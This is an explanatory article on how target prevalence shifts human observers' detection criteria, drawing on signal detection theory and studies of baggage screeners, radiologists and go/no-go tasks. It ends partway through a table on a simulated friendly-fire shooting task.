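# Target prevalence effects on human detection and false alarms

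## How does signal detection theory separate bias from skill?

Target prevalence, often called the base rate, is the share of items that contain what an observer is looking for, such as the share of bags with a weapon inside, mammograms with a cancer, or radar returns from hostile aircraft. Observers miss a larger share of targets when targets become rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect, and raise more false alarms when targets become common. Researchers have studied these shifts in baggage screening, radiology and simulated shooting decisions.

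*The Watching* (Gawron, 2019), a review of vigilance research, recounts that radar operators in the Second World War detected fewer signals the longer they stayed on watch, and that the decline was worse where signals were unlikely. The operators might have become worse at telling aircraft from clutter, or they might have seen aircraft as well as ever but become more reluctant to report them. Signal detection theory, which statisticians and psychologists developed in the early 1950s, provides a way to measure that ability and that reluctance separately.

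### Four outcomes

A baggage screener looks at an X-ray image and decides whether the bag contains a prohibited item. There are four possible outcomes. Flagging a bag that contains one is a hit, and letting it through is a miss. Flagging a harmless bag is a false alarm, and letting it through is a correct rejection.

Two rates summarise a screener's performance. The hit rate, H, is the share of bags containing a target that the screener flags, and the miss rate is one minus H. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless bags that the screener flags. It is easy to use the wrong denominator for F, which is the number of harmless bags, not the number of flagged bags. The share of flags that are correct is a different measure, called the positive predictive value.

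Neither H nor F measures skill by itself. A screener who flags everything has a perfect hit rate without any skill. Overall accuracy is not much better, as a hypothetical example in Wixted's *Signal Detection Theory* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, shows. Two participants try to tell studied faces from an equal number of new ones. Participant A recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly accepts 16% of the new ones. Participant B recognises 98% of the old faces but accepts half of the new ones. According to the theory, their memories are equally good and B is more willing to say "old", even though A is right 84% of the time and B only 74%.

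### Two overlapping distributions

Suppose that every X-ray image gives the screener some level of suspicion, a single number that only the screener has access to. This level varies among harmless bags, since a hairdryer can look much like a pistol. It also varies among bags with targets, since a knife seen edge-on may be hard to recognize. The levels for harmless bags and target bags form two overlapping bell curves, with the target curve further to the right. The screener picks a point on the scale, called the criterion, and flags every bag above it.

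*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example in which the curve for non-targets has a mean of 0, the curve for targets has a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. An observer who sets the criterion at 0.5 says "target" on 93.32% of target trials (hits) and 30.85% of non-target trials (false alarms). Moving the criterion left raises both percentages and moving it right lowers both, so no shift can produce more hits and fewer false alarms at once. That requires the curves to be farther apart, which means a clearer image or a better-trained observer.

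The distance between the two means, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, d'. The position of the criterion, counted from the point midway between the curves, is c. An experimenter cannot look inside the screener's head, but can recover both from the two rates:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. In the worked case, z(H) is 1.5 and z(F) is −0.5, so d' is 2 and c is −0.5. A negative c means the observer has a liberal criterion and leans towards "target", while a positive c means the criterion is conservative. By the same formulas, Wixted's two participants have an identical d' of about 2, but c is 0 for A and about −1 for B.

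The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. Quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the cause is usually a change in the inspectors' criterion. Remedies aimed at the inspectors' eyesight would not address that cause. Stanislaw and Todorov also describe how, in 1949, the president of the Radiological Society of North America drew attention to radiologists who classified the same X-ray differently. This disturbed the profession, which could not explain it until it emerged that the readers were partly just using different criteria. Radiologists then learned to read all the images with a liberal criterion first and to re-read the positive ones with a conservative criterion.

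### Where an ideal observer would put the criterion

The best criterion depends on how common targets are and on what each outcome is worth. Hanover College's *Signal Detection Theory*, a teaching page, gives the example of a wartime radar operator on the south coast of England. A hit might let fighters turn the raid back before it reached land, and a miss might let the enemy catch those fighters on the ground. A false alarm burned scarce fuel and tired the pilots, while a correct rejection let them rest.

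Give each outcome a number and the best policy follows. Let p be the prevalence. After seeing a particular image, an observer should say "target" if the expected gain from doing so exceeds the expected gain from saying "no target". Saying "target" to a real target earns the value of a hit and also avoids the cost of a miss, so the sum of those two is what is at stake when a target is there. When no target is there, the stake is the value of a correct rejection plus the cost of a false alarm. The observer should therefore say "target" only when the evidence is more than β times as likely to come from a target as from a non-target, where

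β = [(1 − p) / p] × [(value of correct rejection + cost of false alarm) / (value of hit + cost of miss)]

Gawron gives the rule in this form. To turn β into a position on the suspicion scale takes one more step. For two bell curves of equal width, the logarithm of that likelihood ratio grows in a straight line along the scale, at a rate of d' per unit. The ideal criterion is therefore

c = ln(β) / d'

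Suppose a screener has a d' of 2 and the payoffs make a miss and a false alarm equally bad. The second bracket then equals 1, so only prevalence matters. The miss rate is the part of the target curve below the criterion, and the false alarm rate is the part of the non-target curve above it.

| Prevalence | β | Ideal c | Targets missed | Non-targets called targets | Errors per 1,000 bags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
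| 50% | 1 | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 159 |
| 2% | 49 | 1.95 | 82.8% | 0.2% | 18 |
| 90% | 0.11 | −1.10 | 1.8% | 53.9% | 70 |

The screener can tell dangerous bags from harmless ones equally well in every row. This ideal observer misses 83% of the targets at 2% prevalence and calls more than half of the harmless bags dangerous at 90% prevalence.

Both results are the best that anyone could do under the payoffs in the example. Among 1,000 bags at 2% prevalence, there are 20 targets. A screener who kept the neutral criterion would miss about 3 of them and flag about 156 harmless bags, making 159 errors in all. Raising the criterion to 1.95 reduces the total to 18. Letting every bag through would produce 20 errors, so a d' of 2 barely reduces errors when targets are this rare. A rise in misses at low prevalence therefore does not by itself show carelessness, fatigue or poor eyesight, because a perfectly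 attentive observer who weighed all errors equally would show it too.

Airports do not weigh all errors alike, because a miss may lead to the loss of an aircraft, while a false alarm takes a few minutes at the search table. To bring the criterion back to neutral at 2% prevalence, the second bracket has to cancel the 49 in the first, so a hit and an avoided miss must together be worth 49 times as much as a correct rejection and an avoided false alarm. Suppose that is the true ratio, but a screener still uses 1.95, the best criterion under equal payoffs. The losses per 1,000 bags are then equivalent to about 813 false alarms, more than double the roughly 311 at the neutral criterion.

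The formula can also be used to work out what relative costs would justify a screener's behaviour. A screener with a d' of 2 who misses half the targets at 2% prevalence has a criterion of 1 and a β of about 7.4. That criterion is optimal if a miss is 6.6 times as bad as a false alarm. If the screener's employer thinks a miss is 100 times as bad, the criterion is too high.

Lowering the criterion helps only up to a point, though. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the ideal observer at 2% prevalence misses fewer than 1% of targets but flags 69% of the harmless bags, which is too many for any airport to handle. Past some point, the only useful improvement is a higher d'.

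### Real observers move too little

People usually move their criterion in the direction the formula prescribes, but not far enough. Some researchers call this "sluggish beta" and others call it conservatism. The second term is confusing because an observer who shifts too little towards a liberal criterion is "conservative" in the size of the shift but liberal in where the criterion ends up.

Showing this requires a comparison within each person. The experimenter fixes the prevalence, computes d' and c from the person's hits and false alarms, computes the ideal criterion, ln(β)/d', from that same d', and checks how far c has moved from neutral toward the ideal. Locke, Gaffin-Cahn and colleagues (2020), in *Priors and payoffs in confidence judgments*, did this with ten people who judged whether a faint striped patch tilted left or right. They first adjusted the tilt for each person so that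 d' was about 1. Then, in separate sessions of 700 trials, they made right tilts appear 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, or awarded more points for correctly identifying one direction than the other. Participants knew the odds, saw them again every 50 trials and got feedback after every answer. Eight of the ten still shifted too little for both the odds and the points. One of the other two moved the criterion the wrong way.

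The group had only ten people, three of whom co-wrote the paper. But the conditions were about as favourable to good calibration as an experimenter can make them, and ignorance of the odds cannot explain the shortfall.

In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested a far larger group, 319 people recruited online. Participants saw two squares of dots for 300 milliseconds and said which held more. On some trials a cue indicated that one side was three times as likely to be right; on others it indicated that a correct answer on one side would earn three points instead of one. The ideal β is 3 in both cases. When the likelihood cue came before the dots, the median criterion for one direction of bias was 0.58, against an ideal of 0.76. With the points cue it was 0.19, against an ideal of 0.69. Across all versions of the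 task, people shifted their criterion roughly three quarters as far as the ideal for likelihood and a third as far for reward.

The likelihood part of that result is weaker than it looks. The cues stated odds of three to one but were right on only 66% of trials, which is odds of about two to one. At the real odds, the ideal criterion falls from 0.76 to about 0.46, and the participants went beyond it. They had no feedback to reveal the discrepancy, so it is fair to judge them by the stated odds. But the experiment then shows that people under-use a stated probability, not that they under-react to a frequency they have experienced. Locke and colleagues' data are better evidence on frequency because the odds were true and feedback was constant. The reward part doesn't have this problem, since the points were real.

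The shortfall extends beyond tasks with tilted stripes and dots. In a paid task with two possible target locations, *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards* reports that people spread their answers more evenly than the odds and payments warranted. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) lists further cases from visual inspection, dental image reading, quality control and military target detection.

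It is less clear why people stop short of the ideal criterion. Locke and colleagues suggest that people may adjust by feel, according to how steeply their gains change as the criterion moves, or that they may care about being right as well as about being paid. The screening example makes adjustment by feel plausible. At 2% prevalence, a screener who moves three quarters of the way to the ideal criterion makes about 20 errors per 1,000 bags, compared with 18 for the ideal observer, a difference too small to notice. The miss rate differs much more. It is 49% halfway to the ideal criterion, 68% three quarters of the way, and 83% at the ideal.

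So under equal payoffs, observers who adjust too little for the rarity of targets miss fewer of them than an ideal observer would. Adjusting too little for the seriousness of a miss has the opposite effect. For the screener for whom a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, rarity should raise the criterion and the seriousness of a miss should lower it by the same amount, leaving it neutral, with 16% of targets missed. If the screener gives rarity three quarters of its proper weight and the seriousness of a miss only a third, as Zheng and colleagues' participants roughly did, the criterion settles at about 0.8 and the miss rate is over 40%. This is a loose extrapolation from odds of three to one. It also assumes that the two effects add up, as they do for an ideal observer but did not for four of Locke and colleagues' ten participants. Still, the example shows that an observer can adjust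 too little for rarity and miss far too many targets.

### How clean is the separation?

The formulas for d' and c assume that both curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov consider equal width particularly doubtful, and testing it requires graded confidence ratings, not just yes-or-no answers. If the widths differ, d' changes when the criterion moves, even though the curves still overlap by the same amount. Donald Broadbent, whose objections Gawron summarises, went further in 1971. He doubted that people can place all their evidence on one scale, that they know how likely each impression is when a signal is present or absent, and that they are always rational.

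Zheng and colleagues found that estimated d' was lower when a cue had shifted people's criterion to one side, although the dots were no harder to tell apart. Their explanation is that a shifted criterion varies from trial to trial, and this variation affects the hit and false alarm rates as poorer perception would. A modest fall in d' at low prevalence is therefore weak evidence that observers see less well.

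Rare targets also make sensitivity harder to estimate because there are few of them to count. A session of 1,000 bags at 2% prevalence contains 20 targets, so one extra hit raises the hit rate by five percentage points. False alarms become scarce as well, and z changes sharply when a rate is near zero. Going from one false alarm to three among the 980 harmless bags lowers the estimate of d' by about a third of a unit. With no false alarms or no misses, the formulas give no finite value for d'. The most common correction, according to Stanislaw and Todorov, changes only the extreme rates: a rate of 0 becomes 0.5/n and a rate of 1 becomes (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of target or non-target trials. This biases the estimate of sensitivity. An alternative that works reasonably well is to add half a hit and half a false alarm to the counts, and one trial to each total, before computing the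 rates. With either correction, an estimate of d' from 20 targets is still rough.

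## How many more targets are missed when they are rare?

Psychologists first measured the effect of rarity in vigilance tasks, in which an observer follows a long run of similar events and responds to the occasional odd one, called a signal. In the late 1960s, W. P. Colquhoun and A. D. Baddeley varied the share of events that were signals. Observers in such tasks find a smaller share of the signals when signals are less likely. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies), that this early work showed that the probability of a signal affected only the criterion, which is how much evidence an observer needs before responding.

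It was not clear that the findings from vigilance experiments would also apply to reading X-ray images. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, points out that the signals in those experiments were brief, so an observer whose attention lapsed for a second could miss one permanently. A mammogram or suitcase image, by contrast, stays on the screen until the reader moves on.

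Theoretical work and studies of past cases suggested that the rarity of a disease could bias radiologists' decisions, but laboratory experiments gave conflicting results. David Gur and colleagues reported in 2003 that prevalence did not affect the area under the ROC curve, which plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every possible criterion. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen image with disease looks more suspicious to the radiologist than a randomly chosen healthy one.

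That measure, the area under the ROC curve, does not change when only the criterion shifts. A screener with a d' of 2 has an area of 0.92 whether they miss 16% of the targets or 83%. In 2008 Gur's team reanalyzed the same data and found that the readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, consider that change consistent with a shift in criterion. The 2003 result was therefore reassuring about the readers' sensitivity, but it did not show how many more lesions they would miss when disease was rare.

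### Searching simulated luggage

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner gave untrained observers a task that resembled an X-ray search of luggage. Observers missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, 16% at 10% prevalence and 30% at 1% prevalence. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, treat this as the first study of prevalence in visual search, and much of the later work is based on its design.

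When targets are rare, each one is more likely to be missed, but the total number of misses can fall. Among 1,000 displays at 50% prevalence, there are 500 targets, and observers who miss 7% of them overlook 35. At 1% prevalence, there are only 10 targets, and observers who miss 30% of them overlook 3.

Prevalence fell by 40 percentage points between the first two conditions and by only 9 between the second and third, yet the miss rate rose more with the second drop. Signal detection theory can explain this because the ideal criterion depends on the odds against a target, which rise ninefold from 50% to 10% prevalence and elevenfold from 10% to 1%. These steps are nearly equal on a logarithmic scale, so they should raise the criterion by nearly equal amounts. If d' stayed constant, the miss rates imply that the criterion rose by about half a unit each time. This fits the theory, though three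 data points are too few to establish a law.

Like the people who judged tilted stripes and dots, the observers seem to have shifted their criterion less than an ideal observer would. If their criterion was neutral at 50% prevalence, their miss rate of 7% implies a d' of about 3. An ideal observer with that d' who weighed misses and false alarms equally would miss 53% of the targets at 1% prevalence, whereas these observers missed 30%.

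These calculations assume that sensitivity did not change, which a miss rate alone cannot confirm. False alarms help test this assumption, because a stricter criterion should reduce them and a loss of sensitivity should not. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tested this with simulated baggage in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*. Misses rose at low prevalence and false alarms fell. Caruso and colleagues cite this work among the studies in which lower prevalence alone raised the miss rate from 10% to 30–40%.

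The word "stubborn" in the title refers to the team's attempts to get rid of the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) counts seven attempts, of which only one, short bursts of common targets with feedback, raised the detection of rare targets. In one of the failed attempts, the team added common targets to the search in the hope that observers would then find the rare ones too. In another, observers looked for several categories of target with different prevalences. If observers missed rare targets merely because they were bored or had given up expecting to find anything, the more common targets should have kept them alert. Observers appear to miss a particular kind of target more often when it is rare, even when they are finding plenty of others.

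Researchers have since found the low-prevalence effect in many other searches. Kunar and colleagues list horizontal lines among vertical ones, letters among similar letters, moving displays, road hazards, skin lesions and mammograms. A horizontal line among vertical ones is very easy to spot, so the effect does not require a difficult image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets when prevalence is 10% or below.

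### Do trained professionals miss rare targets too?

Undergraduates with no training and nothing at stake might give up when professionals would not. The 2017 paper also cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. The figure for screeners comes without a miss rate for the same items at a higher prevalence, so we can't tell how much of it is due to rarity and how much to well-hidden items or poor images.

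In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013), Wolfe, Horowitz and two colleagues tested new officers of the US Transportation Security Administration on images of bags, some with a threat inserted. The officers missed a larger share of threats in blocks of trials where threats were rare than in a block where they were common. However, they also received feedback on their answers in the high-prevalence block, and feedback changes the criterion too. The experiment therefore shows that trained officers miss more threats under the conditions of ordinary screening, which combine rarity with little feedback, but not how much of the difference comes from rarity. It is also weak evidence about officers with years of experience at a checkpoint.

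Experience does not seem to solve the problem in a related job, checking photo identification. Earlier work had shown that novices fail to spot fake IDs when fakes are rare. In *When experience does not promote expertise*, Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021) ran three experiments with professional ID checkers, who also failed to spot them.

The most realistic test took place in a hospital practice with 14 breast radiologists. Over nine months, Evans and colleagues added 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, one by one to the practice's normal screening work. They did this slowly enough that the prevalence of cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists had 5 to 30 years of experience and had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a test case as out of place. Nine months after the last case, six of them read all 100 mammograms, now at 50% prevalence,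 in a laboratory session of about three hours that they knew was an experiment.

The practice missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, while the six readers missed an average of 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. The laboratory figure excludes any case that the reader had already seen in the clinic. The table also gives d' and c, calculated from the published rates with the formulas in the previous section.

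| Setting | Cancers missed | Healthy cases flagged | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, about 1% prevalence | 30% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Laboratory, 50% prevalence | 12% | 27% | 1.79 | −0.28 |

The clinic missed 15 cancers. All six laboratory readers found seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so all 15 were detectable. The study's radiologist had rated six of the seven at the two hardest levels of difficulty, compared with three of the other eight.

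The usual explanation for the low-prevalence effect is that only the criterion changes, and these numbers fit it only loosely. The criterion rose by 0.44, but if nothing else had changed, radiologists who missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic should have flagged about 10% of the healthy cases. They flagged 20%, so measured d' was lower in the clinic. The lower d' could easily be chance, since each clinical rate rests on just 50 readings. Even the fall in false alarms, from 27% to 20%, was not statistically significant. The lower d' could also be partly an artefact, because the clinical figures pool 14 radiologists, and pooling readers with different criteria makes measured d' lower than a typical reader's.

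The two settings also differed in more than prevalence, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge. They could not have run a clinic at 50% prevalence without the radiologists noticing, and they could not have asked anyone to read the thousands of healthy mammograms that a laboratory study at 1% prevalence requires. They argue that motivation cannot explain the gap, because radiologists should try harder for apparently real patients than for an experiment. That is reasonable, but false alarms also matter more in the clinic, where they mean calling a healthy woman back for more tests. In the laboratory, a false alarm has no consequences for a patient. This difference alone should make a sensible reader more willing to flag a case in the laboratory, whatever the prevalence. The study is therefore strong evidence that expert readers miss many cancers in the clinic that they are able to find, and somewhat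 weaker evidence that rarity is the whole reason.

The absolute miss rates also need careful interpretation, because these cancers were harder to detect than a typical set. Some of the 50 came from mammograms that an earlier reader had passed as normal, with the cancer visible only in hindsight. The comparison between the two settings still holds because both used the same cases.

According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, 3 or 4 of every 1,000 women screened in North America are likely to have breast cancer. If the study's rates applied to 100,000 women, 350 of them with cancer, readers using the clinical criterion would miss 105 cancers and readers using the laboratory criterion would miss 42. The clinical readers would also call back about 7,000 fewer healthy women, or roughly 110 fewer for each extra cancer missed. The stricter clinical criterion therefore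 makes sense only if a missed cancer is less than about 110 times as bad as a needless recall. The figure of 110 is uncertain because the test cases were unusually hard and the difference in false alarms might be due to chance.

### Items that almost never appear

Prevalences far below 1% are hard to study in a laboratory because, at 0.1%, an observer has to search 20,000 displays to see 20 targets. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs, then at Duke University, avoided this problem by using data from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for contraband in simulated X-rays of carry-on bags. The data covered about 200 million trials, according to *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science (APS).

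The game had 78 illegal items, and 30 of them each appeared in fewer than 0.15% of trials. Players found these ultra-rare items only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared in more than 1% of trials. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) reports that a logarithmic curve relating an item's frequency to its detection rate fits the data closely (adjusted R² = 0.92). On such a curve, each tenfold drop in frequency lowers the detection rate by about the same number of percentage points. The three miss rates from 2005 suggested a similar pattern over a much narrower range.

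Results from the game also support the idea that the rarity of each kind of target affects detection separately. The same players who found nearly all of the more common contraband missed most of the ultra-rare items. The overall prevalence at a checkpoint can therefore be misleading, because screeners who confiscate water bottles all day may still be poor at finding an item that turns up once a year. The same is true in medicine. Mitroff and Biggs give the prevalence of cancer in mammography as about 0.5%, but one sign of it, distorted breast tissue structure, appears in fewer than 0.05% of cases.

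But nobody assigned items to frequencies at random for an experiment, and some rare items may have been harder to see. Players also had little chance to learn the rare items. Someone who had searched 1,000 bags would have come across a given ultra-rare item once or twice at most, and might have missed it the next time because they did not know what it looked like or that it was forbidden. More practice with the item would solve that problem, which is different from an overly strict criterion. It is also hard to calculate a criterion for each item, because a false alarm on a harmless bag does not belong to any one kind of contraband. Unfamiliarity with the target is a much less likely explanation for the mammography result, because those readers had years of experience and found most of the missed cancers in the laboratory. APS quotes Mitroff as saying that the team had replicated the effect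 several times with the game's data, which by then covered about 1.5 billion trials. More trials make the estimates more precise but do not remove these confounds.

### What the studies show together

Wolfe co-authored the 2005 and 2007 experiments, the screener study and the mammography study, so it matters whether other laboratories find the same thing. Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications by many groups. Each comparison was between a low prevalence (1% to 30%) and a medium one (40% to 60%). The meta-analysis is largely separate evidence because the 29 publications don't include the 2005 experiment, the screener study, the mammography study or the game.

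To combine tasks as different as letter searches and mammograms, the team expressed each change as Hedges' g, the difference between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. For the criterion, g was −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). The minus sign means that observers were more conservative at low prevalence. If criteria follow a bell curve, the average observer at low prevalence is more conservative than about 96% of observers at medium prevalence. This is a very large effect by the standards of psychology. However, we can't convert it directly into a number of extra misses, because that number depends on how widely observers differ in each task.

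Sensitivity did not change reliably (g = 0.13 in favour of medium prevalence, interval −0.11 to 0.37). The interval rules out a loss of sensitivity close in size to the change in criterion, but a small loss is still possible. A small measured loss would not be surprising even if observers saw equally well, because Zheng and colleagues found that a shifted criterion tends to lower estimates of d'.

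The effect varies widely between studies. Caruso and colleagues estimate that about 64% of the variability in the criterion results reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling error. They expect the effect in a new study to fall between −3.50 and −0.10, a range from very large to almost zero. Trial-level feedback accounts for some of this variation, since studies that provided it found larger shifts.

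The criterion shift was also larger when the gap in prevalence was wider. Each additional percentage point between the low and medium conditions went with a further 0.054 standard deviations of shift, so a gap of 45 points should produce a shift about half a standard deviation larger than a gap of 35. Caruso and colleagues describe the relationship as roughly linear, which supports the view that observers respond gradually to prevalence instead of switching into a separate mode when targets are rare.

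A straight line is a poor guide to real screening, however. Most of the low-prevalence conditions in the analysis lay between 2% and 5%, and few studies go below 1%, where airport and cancer screening take place. The choice of curve matters little within the tested range but a great deal outside it. When prevalence drops from 2% to 0.1%, its gap from a 50% comparison condition grows by 1.9 percentage points, so the straight line predicts that the criterion shift will grow by only a tenth of a standard deviation. But the logarithm of the odds against a target, which determines the ideal criterion, grows by more than three quarters. The game data fit a curve closer to the logarithm better than they fit a straight line. If so, people who screen for very rare targets could be far more conservative than the pooled estimate suggests.

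The estimate of −1.80 may also be too large even for the conditions that the studies covered. The smaller, less precise studies reported the biggest shifts, a pattern that arises when small studies with weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues included only published, peer-reviewed work in English, so they would have missed such results. They think real differences between the studies are a more likely explanation. The pattern may also be partly arithmetic, because the standard error of g grows with g itself, so a large effect looks less precise than a small one from the same number of people. However, the team underestimated some effects by treating scores from the same people at both prevalences as independent when a study did not report how strongly they were correlated. Unpublished studies seem unlikely to reduce an effect of this size to zero, but the true average could well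 be smaller.

The effect of missing data is harder to assess. The team found roughly 140 comparisons that met its criteria but could use fewer than half, because the rest did not report enough to calculate d' and c. The excluded comparisons did not necessarily have larger or smaller effects than the included ones, but nobody can check this without the missing data.

Horowitz, who worked on the 2005 experiment, had published an earlier meta-analysis in 2017, with 37 effects from 13 publications. It reached the same main conclusion, that rarity shifts the criterion and leaves sensitivity unchanged. Caruso and colleagues had more data and used a method that allows for the fact that effects from the same publication tend to resemble each other. Horowitz described no such adjustment. Caruso and colleagues could not obtain the data from every study Horowitz had used, so the two sets overlap only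 in part.

Neither analysis found that professionals differ reliably from novices. This agrees with the studies of screeners, ID checkers and mammographers, though it does not prove that the two groups shift equally. The analyses disagree about the effect of image type. Horowitz found smaller criterion shifts in searches of simulated baggage and larger ones in searches for simple shapes. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between baggage and medical images, and had too few studies of shapes to compare them dependably.

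## What happens when most items are targets?

Signal detection theory predicts that when targets are common, people will miss fewer of them and make more false alarms. The ideal observer who misses 83% of targets at 2% prevalence would mistake 83% of non-targets for targets at 98% prevalence. Few experiments have tested this. Most researchers in the field are interested in airports and cancer clinics, where targets are rare, and the 62 comparisons that Caruso and colleagues pooled were all between low and medium prevalence. Non-targets are also scarce when most items are targets, so the false alarm rate may rest on a handful of trials per person.

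### Simulated baggage at 98% prevalence

One explanation for missed rare targets is that observers who hardly ever find anything answer "no target" over and over, get faster at it, and so overlook more targets. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) tested this idea in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* by making targets very common. If people rush whichever answer they give most often, they should rush "target" when nearly every bag contains one.

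Observers searched simulated baggage at 98% and at 50% target prevalence. They raised more false alarms at 98%, but haste doesn't explain this, because their "target" answers were no faster than at 50% and their rare "no target" answers were much slower.

In a second experiment, prevalence rose and fell in a smooth wave over 1,000 trials. Observers' criterion became more liberal as targets became common and more conservative as they became scarce. The time they took to answer "no target" also changed with prevalence, but the time they took to answer "target" did not. Sensitivity did not change either, so misses must have fallen as false alarms rose. This is better evidence than a comparison of two blocks, because practice and fatigue build up in one direction and would not make the criterion shift and then return. Wolfe and Van Wert attribute the results to two thresholds, one for judging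 each item and one for giving up the search.

Findings on speed differ between studies. *Prevalence based decisions undermine visual search* (2013) found that people doing a difficult search reported targets faster when prevalence was high. They answered in a similar pattern even in an experiment with no targets, where every "target" answer was a false alarm. At least some of those answers must have been guesses based on what usually happened.

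Target prevalence in one search can also affect performance in another. Son, Park and Hyun (2016), in *Separating Decision Criteria Between Two Independent Visual Searches Is Difficult*, mixed two searches, one at 10%, 50% or 90% prevalence and the other always at 50%. Prevalence in the first search affected performance in the second when the two used identical items, but not when the items differed. Their conference abstract gives no separate figures for 90% prevalence, so it is weak evidence about common targets.

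### Classifying blood cells

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed two experiments that Jennifer Trueblood and colleagues published in 2021. Students at Vanderbilt University decided whether each image of a white blood cell showed a blast cell, which the instructions described as cancerous. Three specialists had labelled the 300 images, half of which showed blasts. The students got feedback only during practice. Before each block, the experimenters told them what share of the images would show blasts.

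In one experiment, 39 students each completed seven blocks at 25% prevalence, seven at 50% and seven at 75%, in random order. In the other, 57 students began with two blocks at 50% and were then randomly assigned to twelve blocks of 80 images at either 10% or 90% prevalence. In both experiments, the miss rate fell and the false alarm rate rose as blasts became more common. At 10% prevalence, the students missed 51.1% of the blasts, and at 90% they misidentified more than half of the non-blast cells as blasts.

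These numbers are more reliable than most of the evidence on high prevalence. Each student saw 96 non-blast images across the twelve blocks at 90% prevalence, though some may have been repeats, which Epping and colleagues left out of their analysis. The students also knew the prevalence, so there is no doubt that they noticed it. They were classifying cells rather than searching for them in a crowded picture, so the errors can't be due to ending a search too early.

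A false alarm rate above 50% can be optimal when most items are targets, though. At 90% prevalence, an ideal observer with a d' of 2 and equal payoffs would reach 54%, and calling every cell a blast would be right nine times out of ten. The students worked for course credit, and false alarms had no consequences for them. The experiment shows how often people raise false alarms when both errors are equally harmless, unlike in a laboratory, where false alarms send healthy people for more tests.

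Combining several people's answers does not help at these extremes. Epping and colleagues randomly selected seven students' answers for each image and took the majority answer. This reduced errors in most conditions, but it increased misses at 10% prevalence and false alarms at 90%. Majority voting makes an error more likely when each voter is more likely than not to make it. If each of seven independent voters has a 60% chance of misjudging an image, the majority will misjudge it 71% of the time. A second reader working at the same prevalence is likely to share the first reader's bias, so the second reading is a weaker check than it appears.

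### Pressing a button for almost everything

Much of the other evidence comes from go/no-go tasks, in which people respond to one kind of stimulus ("go") and do nothing for another ("no-go"). In the best-known version, the Sustained Attention to Response Task (SART), the digits 1 to 9 appear briefly, one at a time, and participants press a key for every digit except 3. About 89% of trials are "go". If "go" stimuli count as targets, pressing for a 3 is a false alarm and failing to press for another digit is a miss. (Some of the papers call the 3 the target instead.) People typically press for 30–50% of the 3s.

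Wilson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2016) varied the proportion of targets in *Go-stimuli proportion influences response strategy in a sustained attention to response task*. Thirty students (28 of them included in the analysis) saw pictures of two military robots and pressed the spacebar for only one of the robots. Each student did the task with 50%, 65%, 80% and 95% "go" trials (those requiring a press), in random order. They knew the proportion in advance and were told to be both fast and accurate. Each picture appeared for a quarter of a second, and the next followed less than a second after it disappeared.

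As "go" trials became more common, the students responded faster and pressed more often for the wrong robot. When 95% of trials were "go" trials, their false alarm rate was roughly 70%. Misses did not change reliably. Each run had 208 pictures, so each student had only about ten chances to make a false alarm in the 95% condition, compared with 104 in the 50% condition.

False alarms rose slowly at first and then steeply. Wilson and colleagues suggest that there may be a breaking point, somewhere between 65% and 80% "go" trials, beyond which the habit of pressing takes over. The steepening alone is poor evidence for this, because an observer who adjusted smoothly to the odds could also produce an accelerating curve. The ideal criterion follows the logarithm of the odds, which rises by 0.62 from 50% to 65%, by 0.77 from 65% to 80%, and by 1.56 from 80% to 95%. The response times support a breaking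 point a little better, since the largest drop seemed to come between 65% and 80%. But the students may have been close to their physical limit at 95%, which would make the last drop look small.

### Shooting at friends

The same research group, at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, adapted the task to simulated gunfights. In *Friendly Fire in a Simulated Firearms Task* (Wilson, Head and Helton, 2013), 13 people with little firearms experience stood in a hallway with a laser gun. Every four seconds, a research assistant in a balaclava stepped into a doorway about six metres away and aimed a gun at them. A backwards cap meant a foe and a forwards cap meant a friend. Participants had to shoot foes and spare friends as quickly and accurately as possible, and any pull of the trigger counted as a hit. Each person completed 180 encounters with 89% foes and 180 with 11% foes. They also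 did a version with digits on a screen, pulling the trigger with the gun resting in their laps.

| Task | "Go" share | False alarms | Misses | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doorway | 11% foes | 1% | 1% | 1,247 ms |
| Doorway | 89% foes | 33% | 1% | 1,110 ms |
| Digits | 11% | 2% | under 1% | 398 ms |
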